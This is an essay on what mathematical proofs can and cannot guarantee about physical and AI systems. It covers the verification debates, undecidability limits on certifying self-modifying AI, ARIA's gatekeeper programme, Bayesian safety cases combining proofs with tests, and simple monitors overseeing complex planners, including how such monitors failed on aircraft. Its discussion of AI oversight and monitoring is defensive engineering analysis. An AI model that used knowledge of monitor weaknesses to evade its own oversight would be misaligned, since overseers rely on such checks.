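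Other harms involve quantities that nobody measures. Suppose the brake pads shed a dust that damages workers' lungs over ten years. The checks would miss it, because the model has no variable for dust, and speed, gap and deceleration would still match its predictions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* argues that calibrating a model's probabilities cannot by itself resolve uncertainty caused by missing variables or a wrong structure. Somebody has to suspect the dust and measure it before workers fall ill, because by then the exposure has already happened.

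Sometimes the first observation that contradicts the model is the accident itself. A hoist may pass every check on load and speed until its cable snaps, and the next reading shows a falling load. Mitsch and Platzer note that ordinary software can often suspend itself after an error and try something else, but in a physical system there is "no way of reverting time". If an inspector finds broken strands a week earlier, the operator has time to replace the cable.

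## The argument that proofs cannot guarantee physical behaviour

The braking proof relies on measurements of the brake, and the monitor that watches the brake relies on a speed sensor that somebody had to test. However many proofs the engineers add, at least one fact about the vehicle still has to come from observation. Since the 1980s, critics of formal verification have built a general argument on this point:

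1. A proof shows that one statement follows from others. The statements may be equations, programs or specifications, but all of them consist of symbols.
2. A conclusion about a physical object also needs a linking premise, which states that the object behaves as the symbols describe.
3. People can know the linking premise only through observation.
4. Therefore no proof guarantees, by itself, how a physical object will behave.

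The argument is valid and its premises are hard to dispute, but it shows only that a proof can't guarantee physical behaviour by itself. Suppose the engineers are 99.9% sure that the brake will deliver at least 4 m/s². Whenever it does, the vehicle stops within 17.5 m, so they can be at least 99.9% sure that the vehicle will stop within that distance. If the proof has five such premises, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most five in a thousand, even if the errors tend to occur together. The deduction adds no further doubt, but it can't replace checking the premises.

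### A false alarm in 1960

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The people assessing the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

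Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and the designers write both in terms of the same model. Their model left out the moon, so their specification would have left it out too. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

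A specification can also fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification. If the author rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. The author can repair this specification by thinking harder about numbers, but only someone who knows about the moon can notice that it is missing.

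A simulation would not have revealed the problem, because it is also based on a model. Smith put more trust in long use under real conditions, but nobody could test a missile-defence system that way.

He also objected on practical grounds that verifiers in 1985 could handle programs of only up to several hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence needed at least ten million. That gap has narrowed a great deal, as Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries show, but the example of the moon is as strong an argument as it was then.

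### Fetzer and his critics

The philosopher James Fetzer states the argument more provocatively in *Program Verification* (1988). He distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes a machine to do things. He argues that we can prove facts about algorithms by deduction but can learn what a machine will do only from experience. He concludes that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

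Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), that called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Their main complaint was that it attacked a goal nobody held, since researchers in the field had never promised an absolute guarantee of what hardware would do. Fetzer answered, in a response printed below the letter, that no conclusive method applies to physical systems.

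To show that people did hold this goal, Fetzer pointed to Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle discover all the consequences of executing a program from its text, "by means of purely deductive reasoning". The logician Jon Barwise quoted the same sentence when he reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). A reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment". Dudley added that Hoare, after calling computers mathematical machines in 1986, went on to say that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles. Hoare's view was evidently less extreme than the quotation suggests.

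Others who replied to Fetzer accepted the distinction between symbols and machines but thought it mattered less than he did. Barwise describes a reply by Bevier, Young and a different Smith, who argue that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the gap matters little. They see verification as a way of making highly accurate predictions, as in any physical science. Dobson and Randell say that a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

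Barwise finds the same gap between model and reality throughout applied mathematics. A theorem about a model is useful to the extent that the model fits, and models of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines. He is less hopeful about modelling a computer's surroundings. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling an air-traffic system, which depends on what its users believe and how well they handle the controls.

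McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, makes a similar distinction using the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification requires the program to clear an aircraft to land only after it has detected that the previous one has left the runway. The program's text and the rules of its programming language are enough to prove that it meets this specification. Another specification requires the aircraft to land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radios working, pilots obeying instructions, and no aircraft being present that aren't using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these, one could prove that the program meets the second specification too, but only relative to that theory. The ACAS X proof is relative in this way because it assumes that pilots respond within a known delay.

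Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*. Every program, including one that runs on real hardware, satisfies a logically true specification such as "the program halts or it does not", and the proof takes one step. This refutes the sweeping claim that verifying a real program is impossible. However, it gives a passenger no assurance of safety, because a specification that every program satisfies doesn't rule out any accidents.

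None of these replies shows that a proof can guarantee a useful fact about a machine without observation. The disagreement was over how much a proof is worth given that limit, and Fetzer's critics have the better case, because a proof that rules out a whole class of software errors is valuable even if the processor might still overheat.

### Systems that nobody designed

Unlike a computer, an aquifer is not built to match a model. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning establish that it is true. Natural systems are open, so their behaviour depends on inputs that nobody knows completely. Different models can also give the same output.

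For example, in a basic groundwater model, the height of the water table depends on the rate at which rain soaks in, divided by how easily the ground lets water through. If an analyst doubles both figures, the predicted water levels stay the same, but the water moves twice as fast and a pollutant reaches a well in half the time. Measurements of water levels alone can't show which version is right. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that successful predictions can confirm a model only partially.

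This supports the third premise, that only observation can establish the link, and adds that observation can never fully establish it. The warehouse vehicle example combines a brake that its makers designed with a puddle that nobody designed.

### Practical objections to proofs about AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed mathematical proof as the only path to controlling very powerful AI. They discuss safe DNA synthesis, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. Critics have answered that proofs are about symbols and cannot guarantee how the physical world behaves. They have also made practical claims that are logically separate from this argument.

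One claim is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would need to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a simplified cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. For a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't clear whose minds one would need to model.

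Another problem is that nobody could supply the data such a model must start from. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

Critics also note that a proof may cover only a small part of a mission's risk. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

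These claims are about difficulty, so scientific progress could overturn them. The logical argument would hold even if a perfect simulation of the human body existed, because somebody would still have to compare the simulation with real bodies to know that it was perfect.

### Whether AI's help comes too late

In 2024, some critics accepted that AI would make proofs easier to find, but predicted that it would not help much with the hard parts of this work until it was far more capable than people, by which time it would be too late. They pointed out that experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, and doubted that adding human-level AI systems would change much.

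For software, this prediction was wrong. AI has made proofs far less work to produce, and it also helps people decide what to specify before the proof. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The argument about human ability also left out the field's shortage of competent workers. A large supply of them is especially useful when a small program can check everything they produce.

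AI has had mixed success at modelling. In the Algebraic World Model experiments, agents inferred the rules of unfamiliar games well enough to prove useful theorems about them, but some of the inferred rules were wrong. In Aguilar Martín's simulations, language models usually recovered the rule for a wall but never the rule for a freezing patch. No comparable results exist for the human body. AI can propose a model of a cell in an afternoon, but it can't deduce the state of a particular person's cells when nobody has collected the necessary data.

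### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program-testing library with about a million users, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a world model does not solve the safety problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", since the developers must still convince everyone that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

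He is right that the problem moves, but the new problem may be easier. Engineers relying on testing alone would have to try every pattern of braking to find out whether the vehicle always stops within 17.5 m. With the proof, they can instead check whether the deceleration ever drops below 4 m/s², which they can measure on every stop. For DNA, the new problem is harder. Deciding whether to allow one particular sequence is hard, but building a model that predicts how any sequence would affect people is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

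### Four replies to the argument

Defenders of proof have several answers, which bear on different parts of the argument.

| Reply | What it answers | Does it deny the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Every safety method relies on assumptions, and a model makes them explicit | The suggestion that proof is worse off than other methods | No |
| A conservative model need not be accurate | The linking premise, which it makes easier to satisfy | No |
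| Engineers can design systems to suit proof | The practical claim that real systems are too complex | No |
| Known physics covers ordinary conditions | The claim that the link must rest on new observation | Only in part |

Testing relies on assumptions too. Three hundred clean stops in August are evidence about January only if the conditions stay similar, and testers often leave that assumption unstated. Threat modelling can put such assumptions in writing. A proof also shows that the listed assumptions are enough to imply the conclusion, though not that they are true. For example, if the engineers forget the reaction time, they can't derive the stopping distance.

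Using conservative models, which allow more behaviour than the real system shows, addresses the objection that no model is accurate. Such models work well for a brake but would have been little use at Thule. A model that allowed any radar echo to come from something harmless would have covered echoes from the moon, but no echo could then have proved that an attack was real.

The third reply is central to Tegmark and Omohundro's approach. They want engineers to build systems whose safety is easy to prove, rather than try to verify whatever systems already exist. Omohundro's version of a safe DNA synthesiser, for instance, makes only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approving authority, and it erases its keys if anybody tampers with it. It doesn't simulate a human body. Proofs about the signature check are feasible, but they show only that a sequence was signed, so the authority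 has to judge whether it is harmless. Somebody also has to establish that the tamper sensor works and that this machine is the one the proof describes.

Engineers follow design rules for bridges, and most of their bridges stand for a very long time. Omohundro suggests that an AI designer could supply a proof that its bridge obeys the same rules. Critics answer that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could obey all of them and still produce one that falls. The rules can also omit a threat. In March 2024, a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. An engineer could try to prove that a ship will keep its power, but power sources never fail in an ordinary circuit diagram, so the proof would cover only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought to add.

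### How far known physics goes

Omohundro also argues that people already know all the physics they need. He relies on *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, in which the physicist Sean Carroll argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. Accelerators have tested the Standard Model at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves less than ten electronvolts. An engineer therefore doesn't need to worry that undiscovered physics will affect how a brake behaves.

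Critics reply that nobody can use those laws to calculate what a brake will do. Engineers use approximations that suit one material or device and take many of the numbers from experiments. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze would have little hope of predicting the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure. Omohundro's defenders answer that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and can do a more precise calculation when it matters.

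An attacker may exploit physical effects that the approximation leaves out. In the digital model of a memory chip, reading one row has no effect on the others. In a real chip, reading a row over and over can flip bits in its neighbours through ordinary physical processes. Attackers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, to steal cryptographic keys.

Even with complete physics, an engineer would have to measure how worn these particular brake pads are. Physicists also know the laws through observation, though no other empirical knowledge is better tested. So this reply removes most of the doubt about the laws, but not the doubt about the approximations and the state of the machine.

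Omohundro cites Gödel's completeness theorem to claim that any safety property a system really has must have a proof. If this were true, it would refute the conclusion that proofs cannot guarantee physical behaviour. But the theorem applies only to statements that are true in every structure satisfying a given set of axioms, and it guarantees that those statements follow from the axioms. "This brake delivers at least 4 m/s²" is not true in every such structure. It becomes provable only when somebody adds an axiom about the brake, and only observation can justify that axiom.

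### What the undecidability theorems prove

Other arguments concern deduction itself. Even if a model matched the world perfectly, there might be no way to check every AI system against it.

Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program would ever open a certain valve. Take any program P that has no access to the valve, and write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine, for every such P, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

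In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies this theorem to AI with general abilities. Considering only finite machines does not avoid the problem. By a theorem of Trakhtenbrot, no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, so none can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search settles the question for any one fixed finite structure, though the search may take impossibly long.

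Undecidability theorems rule out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but an engineer with one vehicle doesn't need such a checker. The engineer can choose a program that has a proof and reject those that lack one, usually without searching every possible case. Suppose the vehicle's route planner runs a search of unpredictable length. The engineer can make the program stop the search after 50 milliseconds and brake if it has found no route, then prove that the vehicle always responds in time.

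Systems that rewrite themselves are harder to certify. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but the theorem doesn't establish this. A controller that switches every day between two programs, each proven to keep a tank from overflowing, never stops changing and is provably safe every day. More generally, developers could let a system modify itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version is safe. They would then reject some safe improvements that lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a loss of generality, but his theorem doesn't determine how much ability the system would lose.

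Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result. They prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. A system is safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve.

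In the simplest case, let A be a system that judges whether programs finish, and let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "G finishes", G runs forever; otherwise G stops at once. The output "G finishes" would make itself false, so a safe A never produces it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A can never output that answer.

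The proof is sound, and the failure it shows is harmless here because A only abstains, which Panigrahy and Sharan count as safe. They also say that looser definitions might allow all three properties at once. Their result limits how general a safe system can be, but it does not rule out verifying a warehouse controller, which does not need to run its own verifier on itself.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Some cases can still be manageable. Neural-network verifiers face the same difficulty, yet the best of them settle thousands of competition problems. Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete. This problem is closer to Smith's worry about intentions,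 and faster computers won't solve it. Young proposes physical limits that work whatever the software does. A mechanical governor that caps the vehicle's speed would be one example, although somebody would have to test it.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice, has changed its aims since it began. It is a programme of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to Ammann, the programme's director, the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

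The thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that general AI agents can use to write models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Neither reason is that proofs cannot guarantee physical behaviour.

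Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where that argument is weakest because models of computers are so accurate. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries a crew.

Outside software, the thesis qualifies its promises. For example, a planning tool for an energy grid might make recommendations with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". Dalrymple and colleagues had already attached the same condition to their guarantees in 2024. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, the evidence is varied and the causes are uncertain, so according to the thesis the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A proof might then show that an epidemic model always accounts for everyone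 as people fall ill and recover, and that its forecast follows from its stated infection rate. Epidemiologists would still have to estimate that rate from patients.

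## What a safety case can claim from proof and from tests

The warehouse operator has to decide whether the vehicle may run. The engineers can offer a proof about braking, a range of measured decelerations, a record of trials and a monitor, but none of these is enough on its own. A safety case combines them into one argument that shows what supports each step.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a strict way to write a safety case. The engineers state a top claim and break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, the narrower claims must together imply the broader one. If they only make it likely, the step has a gap that could leave room for a safety flaw.

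### A safety case for the vehicle

Suppose the top claim is that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle that comes into view more than 17.5 m ahead. The case has five parts.

| Part | What it contributes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | If the speed is at most 10 m/s, the reaction time at most 0.5 s and the deceleration at least 4 m/s², the vehicle stops within 17.5 m | The proof checker works, and the formulas mean what the engineers think they mean |
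| Fitted range | In 40 hard stops from 10 m/s, the brake delivered between 4.6 and 5.3 m/s² | The stops included the worst floor, load and pad temperature that the vehicle will meet |
| Validation trials | The whole vehicle made 3,000 emergency stops without a collision | The stops were independent and typical of real use |
| Operating domain | The vehicle runs at up to 10 m/s, on sealed indoor floors, with loads of up to 500 kg | Staff keep to these limits |
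| Monitor | Regular brake tests reveal a deceleration below 4 m/s², and the vehicle then lowers its top speed | The floor doesn't change between tests, and the speed sensor is accurate |

Bloomfield and Rushby also call for a side-claim at each step, stating why the narrower claims are enough. Here the side-claim would be that a collision can happen only if the vehicle drives too fast, reacts slowly or brakes weakly. Writing this down reveals a missing cause, because the vehicle could also fail to detect the obstacle. The proof assumes that the half-second reaction time starts when the obstacle comes into view. The vehicle detected every obstacle in the 3,000 trials, but the testers had chosen those obstacles, and a glass door or a pair of raised forks may be harder to detect. The engineers can restrict the top claim to the kinds of obstacle they tested, or write a separate case for the detector.

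The brake's deceleration never fell below 4.6 m/s² in 40 test stops, but the proof requires that the brake always deliver at least 4 m/s². Bloomfield and Rushby treat "something measured" and "something useful" as separate claims, so someone has to justify the step from the first to the second. The justification might be that the 40 stops included hot pads, full loads and the dampest floor the rules permit, and that the 0.6 m/s² margin covers any other variation. If all the stops had started from 4 m/s, no such justification would have been available, and the tests would have missed brake fade.

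### Doubt about reasoning and doubt about the world

*Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) divides every doubt about a safety case into two kinds. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, while epistemic doubt is about whether the premises are true and include everything that matters.

Formal methods can remove most logic doubt. If engineers write the argument in a form a theorem prover can check, an assessor can also experiment with it. For instance, lowering the assumed deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s² makes the proof fail and produces a counterexample in which the vehicle needs 21.7 m to stop.

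A prover can't establish that a proof's premises are true. Rushby illustrates this with a machine-checked version of the ontological argument, a medieval argument for the existence of God. The proof is formally correct, and most readers respond by examining its premises much more closely. Aviation provides a more practical reason to examine premises. Rushby reports that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft began with flawed requirements for the wider system, or with a mismatch between those requirements and the software's.

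Assuming less can reduce epistemic doubt. A detailed simulation of a car's brakes gives the exact deceleration in any given circumstances, which is more than a safety case needs. The safety case may well need the maximum stopping distance, which the simulation doesn't directly give. Rushby argues that a simple limit like this is easier to validate than the equations behind a full simulation. The minimum deceleration of 4 m/s² in the warehouse proof is another such limit.

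Rushby expects completeness to be the hardest part because it is easier to check that a listed hazard is real than to check that no hazard is missing. More work on the braking premise, for example, would not have revealed the glass door.

### The largest doubt dominates

A collision on a given run requires a flaw in the proof, a false premise, or a failure that occurs even though the proof is correct and the premise true, such as a processor that dies in the middle of a stop. The probability of a collision is therefore at most

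P(flawed proof) + P(false premise) + P(residual failure).

This holds even if the three tend to occur together. Suppose the engineers estimate their probabilities at 10⁻⁴, 0.1 and 10⁻⁶, which total 0.100101. A perfect proof checker would eliminate the first and reduce the total to 0.100001. A week of braking trials that halved the second, the probability that the premise is false, would reduce the total to about 0.05.

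The flawed-proof term covers mistakes in the algebra, bugs in the checker, and errors in translating the requirement into a formula. Because such errors can occur, *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists the hazards of formal verification when it relates a program's correctness to the probability that it fails. For a few lines of algebra about a brake, though, this term will usually be the smallest of the three, or close to it.

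Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) apply the same sum to safety claims in general. Suppose an argument shows that the chance of a mishap is 10⁻⁶ per mission, and its readers are 90% sure that the argument is right. If they assume the worst about the other 10%, the chance is

0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1,

which is a hundred thousand times the advertised figure.

The sum is less pessimistic over a long period, because a false premise stays false from run to run, so the engineers count their doubt about the premise only once. Over 10,000 runs, the residual failure probabilities add up to at most 0.01, while the doubt about the premise stays at 0.1. If the engineers are 90% sure of a premise that makes failure impossible, they can be at least 90% sure that the vehicle will never fail.

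### What clean runs add to a proof

Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that if the argument is wrong, every mission ends in a mishap. The vehicle's 3,000 emergency stops without a collision rule that out. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to combine such a record with a prior belief that the system has no faults.

Before the trials, let the engineers be 90% sure that everything the proof assumes is true, including what it assumes about the sensors and software. In that case the vehicle can't hit the obstacle. Otherwise it hits the obstacle with some unknown probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem gives

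P(premise false) = 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ).

The next run can fail only if the premise is false, and then it fails with probability q. So

P(next run fails) = 0.1q(1 − q)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ).

Nobody knows q, so the engineers look for the value that makes this expression largest. The denominator is at least 0.9, so the expression is at most q(1 − q)ⁿ/9. This bound is tiny when q is near zero, because the vehicle hardly ever fails, and when q is large, because the trials would almost certainly have revealed the fault. The bound peaks at q = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(9en), with e ≈ 2.718. For n = 3,000 that is 1.36 × 10⁻⁵. Maximising the exact expression gives a slightly lower figure, 1.31 × 10⁻⁵, at a q of about one failure in 2,900 runs.

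If the engineers consider several values of q possible, the answer is a weighted average of the answers for each value, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The bound of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ therefore holds whatever the failure rate would be if the premise were false.

The same calculation for other starting points shows how proof and tests work together. Each entry is the highest possible probability that the next run fails.

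| Prior confidence in the premise | No trials | 300 clean runs | 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

By the 3/n rule, the 3,000 runs alone give a bound of 10⁻³. This bound and the figure of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that the proof has made the vehicle 76 times safer. The 10⁻³ is an upper limit on the vehicle's failure rate, with 95% confidence and no prior belief about the premise. The 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is the probability that the next run fails, averaged over what the engineers believe. The failure rate itself could be higher, since in the worst case there remains a 3.8% chance that the premise is false and the vehicle fails once in 2,900 runs.

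A fairer comparison uses the same quantity for both. If the engineers had no proof and considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after 3,000 clean runs the next run would have a failure probability of 1/3,002, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. The proof and the 90% lower that by a factor of about 25.

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a pessimistic assumption can make the predicted risk too low. If engineers assume that a vehicle with a false premise always crashes, a single clean run proves the premise true and the predicted risk drops to zero. The worst case is a fault that causes failures just rarely enough to have escaped the trials. Its failure rate depends on what the engineers want to predict, so they have to work out the worst case separately for each prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise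 finds that different predictions have different worst-case priors.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the engineers see a 5% chance that the premise is false and all the trials in effect repeated one trial, say because the testers used the same aisle throughout one dry week. In that case, if the first run passed, all the others would too. So however many clean runs follow, confidence in the premise can't rise above 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives a limit of this form for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. It also finds that a long clean record can eventually reduce confidence in a system, because it begins to look like one test repeated, but only if nobody thinks the system could be perfect.

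A new estimate of b changes neither the proof nor the vehicle, so the 3,000 runs still count. If the engineers retrain a network that the planner relies on, they need both a new proof and new runs.

### How airliners pass

Regulators approve airliners on the expectation that an aircraft type will go its entire life without a catastrophic failure, which testing alone can't show. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that, without other information, n hours without a failure imply only about a 50% chance of another n. But with 90% prior confidence that failure is impossible, the chance of another 3,000 runs without a failure after the first 3,000 is at least 97%.

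Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that this explains how the certification of aircraft software really works. An airliner's most critical software has to meet 71 objectives, most of which concern documents and code and not failure rates. Meeting them makes assessors more confident that the software has no dangerous faults. If p is the probability that it has none, and q is its failure probability per flight if it has some, it survives n flights with probability

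p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ,

which never falls below p. Flight tests then limit how bad q can be.

A test programme might include about 1,000 flights, and an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ in its life. The regulator doesn't need to predict the outcome of all those flights on the first day, because only a few aircraft will fly for the first six months. The tests are enough to support that limited use, and the record from those months then supports a larger fleet for the next six. The warehouse operator could do the same by starting with one vehicle on one shift.

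### What could justify the 90%

The 90% can't come from the proof, which assumes the premise, or from the 3,000 runs, which the calculation has already used.

A track record might support a claim that a system has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two arguments: that the same organisation has made similar products in the same way and they turned out to have no faults, or that the checks it used are known to catch a certain share of faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) also uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Nobody can be certain that an old product has no faults, even if it has run for years without trouble, so Strigini and Povyakalo treat such a product as either faultless or very nearly so.

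Suppose the vehicle's makers used the same procedure to approve brakes at 29 earlier sites, and later experience confirmed the premise at all of them. If the procedure went wrong more than 10% of the time, the chance of such a good record would be less than 5%. The record is therefore decent support for the 90%, provided the new site resembles the old ones. If the new site is the company's first cold store, the support is much weaker.

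Without a track record, the assessors can ask experts. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers imagine 100 systems that passed a given group of checks and estimate how many would ever fail because of the flaws those checks look for. It is hard to know how far to trust these estimates. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well because they find out every day whether they were right, whereas an expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. Bishop and colleagues therefore advise the industry to study its history to find out roughly how often each kind of proved safety claim has turned out to be wrong.

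### A complicated planner with a simple monitor

Nobody could be 90% sure that a large learned planner has no dangerous faults. We could much more easily be that sure about a small program that monitors the planner, such as one that ModelPlex derives from a safety proof. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) work out what a safety case can claim about such a pair.

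The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to call it faultless, and its assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and simple enough that someone might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

Because two such systems may fail together, engineers can't simply multiply their failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by using a different probability for the simple system. Let F be the probability that the complicated system fails on a given demand, and P the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. If the simple system is perfect, it always rescues the other. If it is imperfect, assume that it never does. Both then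 fail with probability at most

P(complicated system fails and simple system is imperfect) = F × P.

F and P can be multiplied here because whether the simple system is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next. If F and P are known, learning that the simple system has a flaw somewhere doesn't change the chance that the complicated one fails on this particular demand.

For a monitor that watches a working controller, Littlewood and Rushby state the result as a rate:

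rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P.

F is now the controller's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share. Suppose the vehicle's planner breaks a safety limit once in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect. Then F × P is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If both rely on a speed sensor that causes both to fail once in 100,000 hours, M is 10⁻⁵ per hour and F × P + M is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A second speed sensor would reduce this total far more than a better proof about the monitor would.

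The 10⁻⁶ is an average over what the engineers believe, like the figure from the Bayesian calculation. If the monitor turns out to have a flaw, the bound for this vehicle goes back to one failure in 1,000 hours.

The engineers' uncertainty about F and P also matters. Littlewood and Rushby quote a later rule for handling it, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the engineers are 95% sure that the complicated system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90% sure that the simple one has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being imperfect, they can be 85% sure that both fail together on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

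Things can go wrong even if the monitor has no faults, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could no longer send its commands. A separate device monitored the tanks for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed, so the monitor was not independent of the system it monitored. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that it should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier.

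In May 1997, an Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls and rolling violently. An onboard monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling faster than that, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank for a while when they needed them most. The monitor did what its designers had specified, but they had chosen a poor sign of a fault, so a proof that the monitor met its specification wouldn't have helped.

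A monitor can also raise false alarms, and how much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If it makes a warehouse vehicle slow down for a minute, modest assurance is enough. If a false alarm could cause a crash, Littlewood and Rushby would want either a far stronger case that the monitor never raises one, such as a one-in-a-million chance that it is imperfect, or tests showing that it seldom would.

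### What assessors ask of a learned model

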